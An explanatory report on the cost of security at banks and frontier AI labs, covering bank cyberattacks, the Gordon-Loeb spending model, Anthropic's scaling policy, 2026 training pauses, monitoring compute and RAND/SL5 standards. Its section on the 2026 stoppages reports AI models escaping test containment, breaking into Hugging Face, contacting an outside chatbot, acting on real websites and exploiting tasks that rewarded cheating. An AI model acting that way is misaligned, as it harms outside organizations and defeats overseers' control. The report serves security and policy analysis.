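In September 2012, denial-of-service attacks began to disrupt the websites of several large American banks. The attacks stole nothing, but they flooded the sites with meaningless traffic so that customers couldn't get through. A group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters took credit for the attacks and said they were a protest against a video that insulted Islam. In 2016, US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the attacks, all of whom worked for two companies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

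According to the indictment, the attackers started on a small scale in late 2011. From September 2012 they struck almost weekly, usually between Tuesday and Thursday during business hours, and continued until mid-2013. They hit 46 companies, most of them in finance, on at least 176 days. At their peak, they sent 140 gigabits of data per second, and hundreds of thousands of customers lost online access to their accounts.

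The companies spent tens of millions of dollars dealing with the attacks. Even a total of $90 million would average only about $2 million per company. The banks' records and payment systems kept working, and the attackers did not take customer data. The attackers seem to have wanted to embarrass and inconvenience the banks, so the episode is weak evidence of how the banks would have coped with a state trying to destroy their records.

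JPMorgan, one of the targets, spent heavily on security afterwards. Softpedia (2014) reports that it spent $200 million in 2012 and had 600 people working on security. By 2018 spending had tripled. Revenue grew much more slowly, so security's share of it rose from about 0.2% to 0.5%. The Iranian attacks were probably only part of the reason for the increase. In the summer of 2014, when the bank was on its way to spending $250 million a year, criminals stole contact details for 76 million households and 7 million small businesses. Like Y-12, the bank had not made a cheap and fairly obvious fix despite its large security budget. Press reports traced the break-in to a server that did not require a second proof of identity at login.

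### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

SWIFT is a network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. In February 2016 hackers used it to steal $81 million from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer and said he worked for his government.

The hackers got into Bangladesh Bank's network by sending employees emails that looked like job applications, then spent about a year inside it learning how the bank made payments. On a Thursday night, just before the Bangladeshi weekend, they used the bank's SWIFT connection to send 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the bank kept an account. The orders totaled $951 million. The hackers had also tampered with the software that printed a record of each payment, so staff saw no printout of the orders.

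The New York Fed carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million. One sent $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, but the thieves had misspelled "foundation", so a bank along the way asked about it and the money came back. The other four reached accounts in Manila, and most of that money disappeared through casinos. The Fed held up the remaining 30 orders, apparently in part because the Manila branch's address contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a company or ship on a sanctions list. Luck saved Bangladesh Bank far more money than its security did. A police investigator told reporters that the bank had no firewall and connected its computers with second-hand switches that cost $10 each.

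In the Bangladesh theft, the thieves broke into a member bank, whose instructions every other member trusted, and not into SWIFT's central systems. A year earlier, thieves had used the same approach to take about $12 million from a bank in Ecuador, but SWIFT did not hear about that case until after the Bangladesh theft.

SWIFT responded with a security program for all its members. In 2017 it published 16 mandatory controls and 11 optional ones. Among other things, members had to separate the computers that connect to SWIFT from the rest of their network, require a second proof of identity at login, limit the number of people with administrator rights and check for unusual payments. Each member reports every year whether it complies. SWIFT can tell regulators about members that don't, and other banks can ask to see a member's report before deciding how far to trust that member.

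By the end of 2017, members that sent more than 99% of the network's messages had filed a report. But a member could file a report without complying, and SWIFT at first relied on members' own accounts, much as the Pentagon relied on contractors' before it began certifying them. Since 2021 SWIFT has required an independent assessment, which a bank's internal auditors may carry out. Each bank pays for the controls itself, and its IT budget includes the cost.

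The controls have not stopped every theft. In May 2018, hackers stole about $10 million from Banco de Chile while staff were busy with thousands of computers that the hackers had disabled as a distraction. But the thieves behind the Bangladesh theft seem to have found easier victims. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025, over 18 times the amount taken from Bangladesh Bank.

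Even a state may move on to easier victims if it only wants money, but a state that wants the most capable AI model has few other places to get it.

### Faster attacks and slower work

The cost of defending a bank rose sharply in 2026, when AI became very good at finding software flaws. In April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model with this ability, and at first gave only selected partners access. In June, five intelligence agencies warned that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and harder to stop, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around* (2026).

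Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, reports that the bank brought in 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 existing staff fix a backlog of flaws. CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026), a Chinese account of the same announcement, reports a cost of more than $200 million. That figure also includes fixing the bank's controls against money laundering, and the bank did not give a breakdown. If each contractor cost $300,000 a year, together they would cost $75 million a quarter, so much of the total may be unrelated to AI. The bank expects the cost to fall once it has cleared the backlog.

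Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, reports that the European Central Bank told banks to speed up their repairs, while US regulators had set no formal expectations. *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Japan's central bank and financial regulator expected firms to start strengthening their defences within about a month, and that Dimon compared using frontier AI for defence to buying fire extinguishers from arsonists. Banks face a separate bill for encryption that quantum computers can't break, which Quinn (2026), in *Banks Face Multibillion-Dollar Cyber Overhaul*, puts in the billions of dollars.

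There is very little evidence on how much all this slows a bank's other work. *200 days into the frontier* (2026), by JPMorganChase's technology leaders, says that attackers are finding flaws at "warp speed", that repairs are not keeping up, and that critical flaws can set off urgent, large-scale repairs. Such repairs presumably take engineers away from new products, but JPMorgan gives no figures for delayed releases or lost hours. The engineers' time would also belong in the direct share, like that of the product engineers Anthropic moved to security.

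In the 2020 survey report, Deloitte warned security teams against looking like "a roadblock to innovation", which suggests that some colleagues already saw them that way. Bank of America said it had made its technology teams about 10% more efficient. A gain that large could easily hide a security-related slowdown of a few percent from anyone looking only at output.

Even if each employee loses only a little time to security measures, the total could exceed the working time of the whole security team. Suppose each of JPMorgan's 256,000 employees in 2018 lost ten minutes of an eight-hour day to extra logins, blocked files and requests for access. That is 2.1% of their time, or about 5,300 full-time jobs, compared with just over 3,000 people working on security at the bank. The ten minutes is a guess, but a bank could easily measure the actual figure, and it is odd that none seems to have published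 one.

### How much a company should spend

Surveys show what other companies spend on security, which may be too much or too little. The best-known result in Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* is that, under certain assumptions, a company should spend no more on extra protection than about 37% of the loss it expects without it.

In their model, *v* is the chance of a successful breach if the company spends nothing more on security, and *L* is what the breach would cost, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the chance of a breach to *S*(*z*), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company should keep spending as long as another dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar.

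It is easiest to see where the 37% comes from if every fixed amount of spending cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion:

*S*(*z*) = *v*e⁻ᵏᶻ

A larger *k* means that protection is cheaper. The best amount to spend is ln(*kvL*) / *k*. With *x* = *kvL*, this is ln(*x*) / *x* of the expected loss. That fraction reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 37%, when *x* equals e, about 2.72. When *x* is below 1, protection costs more than it saves and the company should spend nothing.

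The table works this out for a company with an expected loss of $100 million.

| Cost of halving the risk | Best amount to spend | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $0 | $100 million |
| $50 million | $24 million | $72 million |
| $25 million | $37 million | $36 million |
| $10 million | $28 million | $14 million |
| $1 million | $6 million | $1 million |

The company spends most when the cost of protection is moderate. Gordon and Loeb similarly argue that a company may do better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information, because the most vulnerable information may cost too much to protect.

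Under the model, JPMorgan's $600 million in security spending made sense only if the bank would otherwise have expected to lose at least $1.6 billion a year, or 1.5% of its revenue. That seems quite likely for a bank that moves trillions of dollars a day.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later showed that the 37% limit holds for many other relationships between spending and risk. The article also acknowledges that papers by Willemson and Hausken found cases where the limit fails. It fails most obviously when protection does nothing until it is nearly complete. If spending $90 million would eliminate a $100 million expected loss, but spending $80 million would not reduce it at all, the company should spend $90 million. Protection against a state may well work this way. A company that isolates nine of the ten networks holding its model weights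 has spent most of the money, but a thief can still steal the weights through the tenth.

The model also includes only the company's own losses. When a bank's website goes down, its customers can't pay their bills, but the bank loses money from their trouble only if they leave or sue. Gordon and colleagues later added losses to outsiders to the model. If a breach would do twice as much harm to outsiders as to the company, the total expected loss triples, and the spending limit rises to 110% of the company's own expected loss. No company would spend that much for its own sake, so somebody else would have to require it or pay for it. The gap could be much wider for an AI company if a thief could use its AI model to attack other people.

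Companies also have to guess *v* and *L*, and the model assumes that both stay constant. Maryland Smith Research (2026), from the university where Gordon and Loeb developed the model, repeats the 37% guide and acknowledges this limitation, but notes that users can update their estimates. Updating works for gradual changes, but it would not have helped Bank of America much in April, when a new AI model exposed more flaws than the bank's staff could fix. A determined attacker also deliberately changes *v* by looking for whatever the company has not protected.

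## What AI companies spend on security now

In 2025 Anthropic forecast how much of its staff would have to work on security, but it has since dropped the forecast from its policy. The security burdens that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 are mostly delays, such as stopped training and suspended tests, along with some computing power diverted to watching their own models.

Company-wide security figures for Google, Meta or SpaceX would reveal little about their AI divisions, because their security teams also protect email, social networks and rockets.

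### A forecast of 5 to 10% of staff

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set voluntary rules that required stronger protection for more capable models. In it, Anthropic forecast that meeting one level of protection, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, would require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to be dedicated to "security and security-adjacent work".

This direct security share is measured in staff. On a fixed budget, it would stretch a 24-month project to between 25.3 and 26.7 months, before counting any slowdown. It is somewhat higher than the Manhattan Project's 1.5 to 5.9%, and several times the share of JPMorgan's employees who work on security. If wages are again assumed to be a fifth of the budget, the share of spending would be only 1 to 2%.

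The policy doesn't define "security-adjacent". The term might include engineers who mainly keep systems running, which would make the forecast too high as a measure of protection. The forecast also leaves out computing, buildings and outside testers.

The standard did not aim to stop everyone:

| Attackers covered | Attackers excluded |
|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, hacktivists and terrorists | State programs that specifically target Anthropic |
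| Corporate espionage teams | About ten other groups with state-level resources |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders working for a state |
| Employees with no access to systems that process model weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

Before May 2025, the only insiders the standard excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The change that month also excluded the people best placed to copy the weights, though Anthropic (2026) describes it as a minor revision to a footnote. Klaus Fuchs and Edward Snowden were similarly well-placed insiders.

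Anthropic's reason was that the standard addressed two dangers. One was that a model might help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic thought large numbers of such people were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to obtain stolen weights. The other was that AI systems might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft. This reasoning is sound for those two dangers, but it doesn't cover a state that wants the model for itself. Anthropic therefore expected to need the 5 to 10% mainly to defend against criminals, and defending against a determined state would presumably take more.

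### What replaced the standard

Version 2.2 also said that a model able to speed up AI progress dramatically would need, at a minimum, protection against theft by states. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time.

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The July edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security at about level four of RAND's five appears only in the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic itself promises "moonshot" research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers, which it had launched by April, and comprehensive records of its AI development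 that would help it spot threats. The July edition doesn't give a budget or a share of staff for any of this.

Anthropic makes some conditional promises to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its rivals at that level have strong protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. But if a rival is close behind and poorly protected, which may well be the most likely case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a delay.

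The July edition also changed who can read Anthropic's unredacted reports on the risks of its models. Previously, all employees with regular clearance could read them. Anthropic now guarantees access to at least 200 people instead, partly because the company is growing. This is a small step towards compartmentalization, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has slowed anyone's work.

### The stoppages of 2026

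In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company first responded by halting research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then decided case by case what else could resume.

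OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. When OpenAI published the announcement, its largest planned run and many tasks involving Astra, a model it had not yet released, were still on hold.

A month later, on 20 September, another model, used for internal research, found a gap in its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company said it would start a new training run rather than resume training the model responsible. That adds to the delay, because much of the computing already done for the old run is presumably wasted. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security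 overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October without internet access.

Anthropic also halted some of its own work. It found that its models had reached real computer systems during tests run by an outside company, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing the records. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks. In October, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Tests that depend on the real internet presumably have to wait or use a simulation.

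| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most new product features | From spring until early summer for most teams |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations | At most 39 days |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Unknown; on hold on 18 August |
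| OpenAI | Training and tool use for its most capable models | At most 11 days |

A model affected by both of OpenAI's training pauses would have lost up to 25 days, or 7% of a year. If the largest planned run also had to wait until 1 October, its delay after the August announcement alone was more than six weeks. Los Alamos lost the equivalent of 3 to 10 weeks of all its work in its 2004 stand-down, whereas OpenAI continued its other research and product work during its pauses.

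Security was only one reason for these delays. OpenAI held back its largest run partly to gather evidence that its models would behave as intended. Both companies were mainly trying to contain their own models, whereas a project worried about foreign spies would be trying to keep out intruders. Some measures do both, such as disconnecting a training cluster from the internet. Other delays had nothing to do with security and shouldn't be counted. In April, for example, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month to fix faulty tasks that rewarded cheating.

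In the clearest case of ordinary security work, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers in the spring, though some worked on reliability and privacy. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. If the engineers were away for three months on average, the company gave up about 38 person-years of product work. In a company of 3,000 people (a round number, not Anthropic's headcount), 150 engineers would be 5% of the staff, so this temporary effort could have matched the bottom of the range Anthropic had forecast for permanent security work.

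Some of the cost also fell on other organizations. Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check their isolation before each evaluation and watch the tests as they run. This takes the testers extra hours, which won't appear in Anthropic's accounts.

### What the pauses cost in money

OpenAI says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no amount. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports outside experts' estimate for one small part of the cost. They estimated that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million.

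The computing for the investigation cost less than 0.1% of OpenAI's spending in the second quarter of 2026. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion for that quarter, which implies costs of $19 billion.

The two-week pause could have cost much more. If the work that stopped normally accounted for a tenth of OpenAI's spending, and everything involved sat idle, the company wasted about $290 million. The tenth is a guess, and not everything sat idle. According to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, another Chinese report, OpenAI moved many researchers and much computing power to monitoring and to alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. The report also says that executives didn't estimate how much delay the new security process would cause. Sam Altman, the chief executive, still expected to release new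 models soon but said the pause would affect later ones.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. 刘 reports that some people online suspected companies could use a safety pause as an excuse for a training run that was going badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so, but "great cost" is hard to interpret without a figure.

The pauses seem to have improved security somewhat. During the second one, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and BNN Bloomberg reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. But OpenAI's work in August was evidently not enough to prevent the September escape. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but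 the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

### The 20% spent on monitoring

In its August announcement, OpenAI estimates one continuing cost of security. Monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it, though the company says the figure varies substantially from one task to another.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so the 20% figure doesn't mean that monitoring uses a fifth of all its computers. The effect on a project depends on the share monitored. The table assumes a project whose progress is limited only by a fixed supply of computers.

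| Monitored inference as share of all computing | Extra computing needed | Length of a 24-month project (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 24.5 |
| 25% | 5% | 25.2 |
| 50% | 10% | 26.4 |
| 100% | 20% | 28.8 |

The last row is an upper limit, since training also includes computing that is not inference. A company that can buy more computers pays extra instead of waiting.

Even the monitoring in the first row could be expensive. If half of OpenAI's spending goes to computing, and a tenth of that computing is monitored inference, monitoring would cost $190 million a quarter, or 1% of the company's total spending. At that rate, a year of monitoring would cost more than JPMorgan's entire security budget in 2018. The Next Web reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to its customers.

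Monitoring belongs in the direct security share, but a count of security staff would not include it. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon. If that happens, staffing figures like Anthropic's 5 to 10% will become less useful as spending moves from salaries to computing.

### Why a company may spend too little

Much of the harm from weak security at an AI company falls on people outside it. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. Those organizations had to investigate, and OpenAI pays their costs only if somebody forces it to. Better security also benefits outsiders. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, and everyone who uses the tool gained from the discovery.

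Competition adds to the problem, because a company that slows down alone may lose business to a rival that doesn't. Suppose two companies can each spend $300 million on protection. Protection reduces a company's own expected loss from theft by $100 million and the expected harm to outsiders by $900 million. If only one company buys it, that company also loses $500 million of business to the other. The table shows the outcomes, in millions of dollars, relative to neither company buying protection.

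| | First company | Second company | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first protects | −700 | +500 | +900 | +700 |
| Both protect | −200 | −200 | +1,800 | +1,400 |

Society does best if both companies protect themselves, but each company makes more money without protection, whatever the other does. An agreement between them would remove the $500 million penalty for going first, but each would still end up $200 million worse off, so neither has a financial reason to sign. Coordination between companies is therefore not enough in this example, and somebody has to represent the outsiders.

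The numbers are invented, and a company could lose much more than $100 million from theft. If a rival could copy its best model and sell it, the company might want strong protection out of self-interest. But the example may also overstate how much outsiders gain when only one company protects itself. They gain much less than $900 million if a thief can take an equally good model from the unprotected rival.

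The companies acknowledge some of this pressure. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy says that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". According to 刘, OpenAI's investors were already disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's when the company announced the August pause.

OpenAI paused anyway, which counts against the simplest version of the argument. Anthropic had also put security ahead of new products in April, before its incidents became public. But these sacrifices were limited. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both companies slowed or paused some work but neither was stopping.

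In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for governments to require all AI developers, and the companies that run or use their models, to secure the systems they control. It also supported government action to "shift incentives" so that safety keeps up with capabilities. OpenAI may benefit from such rules, because they could be easier for a large company to afford than for its smaller competitors. The rules would still address the problem in the table if governments enforced them.

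### The case for proportionate security

Anthropic has argued since 2023 that a model's protection should be proportionate to the danger it poses. A company that guarded every model as if it were a weapon would slow harmless research and have fewer security staff to protect its most dangerous models. The Commission on Science and Security gave the Department of Energy similar advice in 2002.

The same principle explains why the ASL-3 standard left out states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic expected to confirm through testing that the models covered by the standard would not meaningfully increase such a state's ability to do harm. If a state gains little from a theft, preventing it isn't worth much delay. However, the tests measure only the harm a state could do with the stolen model. The state could also use the theft to catch up with the company in AI development, even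 if the model itself was harmless.

Version 3 of the policy also argues that if one developer paused development to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This could be true, but it is a convenient argument because every company can use it to justify not going first. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

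The policy also suggests a way to make strong security cheaper. Companies and governments bound by a credible safety agreement would not have to treat each other as potential thieves, so they would need to defend only against outsiders. The saving could be large if the agreement included the most capable states, but it would depend on being able to tell whether they were keeping to it.

Proportionate security is difficult in practice mainly because models can improve in months, while secure buildings and hardware can take years. A company that waits until a model is dangerous will secure it too late. In April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company already had a model that well-resourced attackers would want to steal, and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

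## What protecting an AI project against states would cost

Nobody has yet built an AI project that could withstand a determined attack by a capable state, so estimates of the cost rest on draft standards, expert opinion and comparisons with older programs. These estimates give some idea of spending and waiting times, but almost none of how much security would slow the work, which could easily outweigh everything else.

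### The attackers on RAND's scale

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced RAND's five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to an attacker with certain resources. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues use the same attackers to work out how a company could protect its research secrets.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
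|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups; also insiders, who have less money but more access | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

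The SL5 attacker's 1,000 people have expertise years ahead of anything public. Their government also gives them legal cover, intercepted communications, and the access it has built up over decades to other people's systems. RAND thinks the leading states can run more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 ones.

RAND is also less confident about SL5, the top level of its scale. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks at its level, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim the same of an SL5 system. A company could therefore pay for everything SL5 requires and still have its model stolen.

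### What the draft standard requires

The most detailed list of protections is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first draft came out in March 2026. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, wrote it with help from security staff at AI companies and former government officials. The draft contains no prices or estimates of lost productivity. It also covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a complete standard would cost more to implement than this draft.

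| Measure | Main requirement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No connection between the project's network and any outside network | Speed |
| Weight enclaves | Isolated areas for all systems that use the weights directly | Speed |
| Limits on outgoing data | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave an enclave | Speed |
| Secure buildings | Construction to SCIF standards, with shielding against radio leaks | Money and lead time |
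| Two-person rules | Two authorized people in every secure area, and two approvals for sensitive operations | Speed and pay |
| Staff vetting | Five levels of checks and monitoring | Lead time and recruitment |
| Hardware checks | Chips with built-in protection, and inspections for tampering | Lead time |

With an air gap, engineers could still work away from the data centre, in offices connected to it by encrypted links. Each link would need two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a hidden flaw. Every desk on the network would have to be in a secure building, with no wireless devices, cameras or video calls. A programmer who wanted to look up an error message online would have to go to a computer outside the secure area.

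Anything from outside, such as training data or code, would first go to a separate staging area for automated screening. People would then review whatever the screening flagged. The cost of that review depends on the number of false alarms. If a project brings in a million files a day and the screening wrongly flags 1% of them, reviewers have 10,000 files to check. At five minutes each, that is a day's work for about 104 people. The draft lets companies check only a sample, which would save most of that labour.

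Inside a weight enclave, researchers could not write and run code interactively. They would have to test each program and have it cryptographically signed before it ran. This would especially hurt research on a model's internal workings, which needs direct access to the weights. The draft reduces this harm by letting most other experiments run outside the enclaves, including ones that the protected models design. Researchers could therefore keep using the newest models as assistants, within limits.

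Each enclave would have to fit in one facility, with no direct network connection to any other enclave. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which the Task Force lists among its main open questions. It mentions one speculative alternative, in which sites would exchange training updates once a day on hand-carried drives. For a company whose computers are spread over several regions, this could be the most expensive rule in the draft.

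The cap on outgoing data works because a model's weights are so large. Dean (2025) projects that a frontier model will take up about 8 terabytes in December 2026. The projection is from *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario about a race between American and Chinese AI projects. With a cap of about 127 kilobytes a second, copying a model of that size would take two years. At four bytes per token (the word fragments in which models write), that cap allows about 32,000 tokens a second, enough for 1,000 AI agents each writing 32 tokens a second.

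A company running 10,000 agents would have to reduce how much data they send out. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a plan for less capable models to follow. Even a tight cap would not protect research secrets. Dean assumes that a thief could do serious damage with one kilobyte of them a month, which this cap would let through in less than a hundredth of a second.

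Secure buildings mostly require money and time. They need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, soundproofing, and double-door entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another. Someone must respond to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. Racks that hold the weights need their own radio shielding, but the Task Force has not decided how much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted such measures were worth the money, while people from intelligence agencies mostly thought them essential.

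The two-person rule could be very expensive as written. Only staff with the highest level of vetting, which the draft intends for custodians of the weights, could enter a secure area without an escort. Every desk on the network is in a secure area, so 500 researchers would all need either that vetting or an escort all day. If one escort could watch five researchers, the project would need 100 escorts on every shift. Vetting all 500 as custodians would be cheaper but would leave no small, specially trusted group. A later version of the standard will probably fix this.

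A private company can't run a government background investigation, so the draft substitutes a questionnaire modelled on the government's, with interviews for people at the two highest levels. Staff at the top level would repeat the screening every 13 months and accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. The Task Force isn't sure private vetting can be good enough against a state.

In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who leads the Task Force, said government clearances are too slow for AI companies, which also employ many foreign citizens in positions that would be hard to fill with Americans. The policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that security at the top two levels would "severely impact" recruitment, retention and the speed of research.

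Chips need the longest planning. The draft requires them to keep data encrypted and hidden even from the computer they sit in. Manufacturers have to design in this protection before production starts, so a company that waits until it needs such chips can't get them quickly at any price. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chipmakers do not design against attackers who can physically reach the chip.

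### Money, time and government help

The only published cost for a full set of secure facilities seems to be in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study. Nevo proposes data centres that the US government would own and private partners would help run, much like the weapons laboratories. He puts the cost at "tens of billions" of dollars, without a breakdown. Security probably accounts for less than half of that, since a very large AI data centre can cost tens of billions without any special protection, mainly because of its chips.

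Nevo would start with small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them from scratch. They would reveal design problems before anyone committed to a large building, and could protect a model found to be dangerous after it was trained. He argues that developing these options doesn't slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them yet. That is mostly right, although the work would take money and security engineers away from other uses.

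Money alone may not buy speed. At a workshop on AI security in November 2024, the organizers asked participants whether they agreed with several statements. Dean reports the answers of the 27 who responded:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal model weights from a US company before 2030 | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| No company will achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help | 63% | 19% | 19% |
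| With a budget above $100 billion and top priority, the government could bring a whole frontier AI project to SL5 in under six months | 22% | 22% | 56% |

The respondents chose to attend a workshop on AI security, so they were probably more worried about theft than most experts. Their doubts about the six months are more convincing, because if people who work on security want governments to attempt it, they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how long it takes.

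In a smaller poll in January 2025, about ten people gave a 41.5% chance that OpenAI's giant Stargate data centre project, or a cluster of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. That now looks optimistic, because RAND's assessments in late 2026 placed OpenAI at SL3 or slightly below.

Dean estimates that a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to get from level three to level five. The evidence is thin, and some of it comes from a question about whether the US government would respond urgently to a theft, not how long the work would take.

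The Task Force hopes to do better by preparing in advance. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from IST, the think tank that hosted the group, gives the goal as letting companies switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The March draft sets the target at six months, with the option ready by 2028 or 2029. IST also thinks that on the current path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

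The switch takes six months if a project has already spent years preparing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that secure buildings, official accreditation and a supply of cleared staff can each take years. A 24-month project would take 27 months if it has prepared and works at half speed during the switch, but 36 months if it hasn't prepared and stops for the 12 months in Dean's estimate.

### How much strict security would slow research

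Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret US programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She had some reason to stress the drawbacks of the government's methods, because she was arguing for new ones. But RAND's experts broadly agreed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the rules to become a noticeable burden at level three and to reshape how a company works at levels four and five.

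At level five, staff who know the most sensitive research secrets could not work remotely, would face limits on travel and might have to live on site. Nobody could belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. RAND considers this rule particularly hard on AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. A company could divide the work so that few people need two compartments, but it would have to know in advance which ideas researchers would need to combine.

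None of these sources gives the slowdown as a percentage. RAND's experts argued mainly about whether strict security was worth the burden. Both sides generally accepted that it was needed and that the burden would be heavy. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them were guessing about other people's work. RAND lists only one of its 20 workshop participants as having expertise in AI research.

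*Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a project description from the research training program MATS, says the Task Force is building prototype SL5 data centres with AI companies and plans to measure how productive researchers are behind an air gap. Even a small trial would be better than current guesses, although volunteers in a short test may tolerate rules that would make them quit after a year.

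### Whether AI will make protection cheaper

Much security work is tedious, and companies often skip it because people's time is expensive. AI could read every command employees type and stop the suspicious ones. It could also write detailed permissions for each program, which people rarely do, or carry out risky maintenance so that no human needs direct access to the weights. If this worked well, researchers would wait minutes for an approval that now takes days.

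AI could also reduce the number of people a company has to trust. In Dean's scenario, the leading American company has 2,000 employees with access to its most important research secrets at the end of 2026, but only 100 a year later, because AI does most of the research. In the January 2025 poll, respondents put the chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would contain at least one spy or coerced person at 51%. If everyone is equally and independently likely to be that person, the chance for each is about 0.36%, which gives these results:

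| People with access | Chance of at least one spy |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.9% |
| 200 | 51% |
| 100 | 30% |

So even a drastic cut in access would leave a serious risk. It would also ruin research unless AI could do the work of the 1,900 people who lost it.

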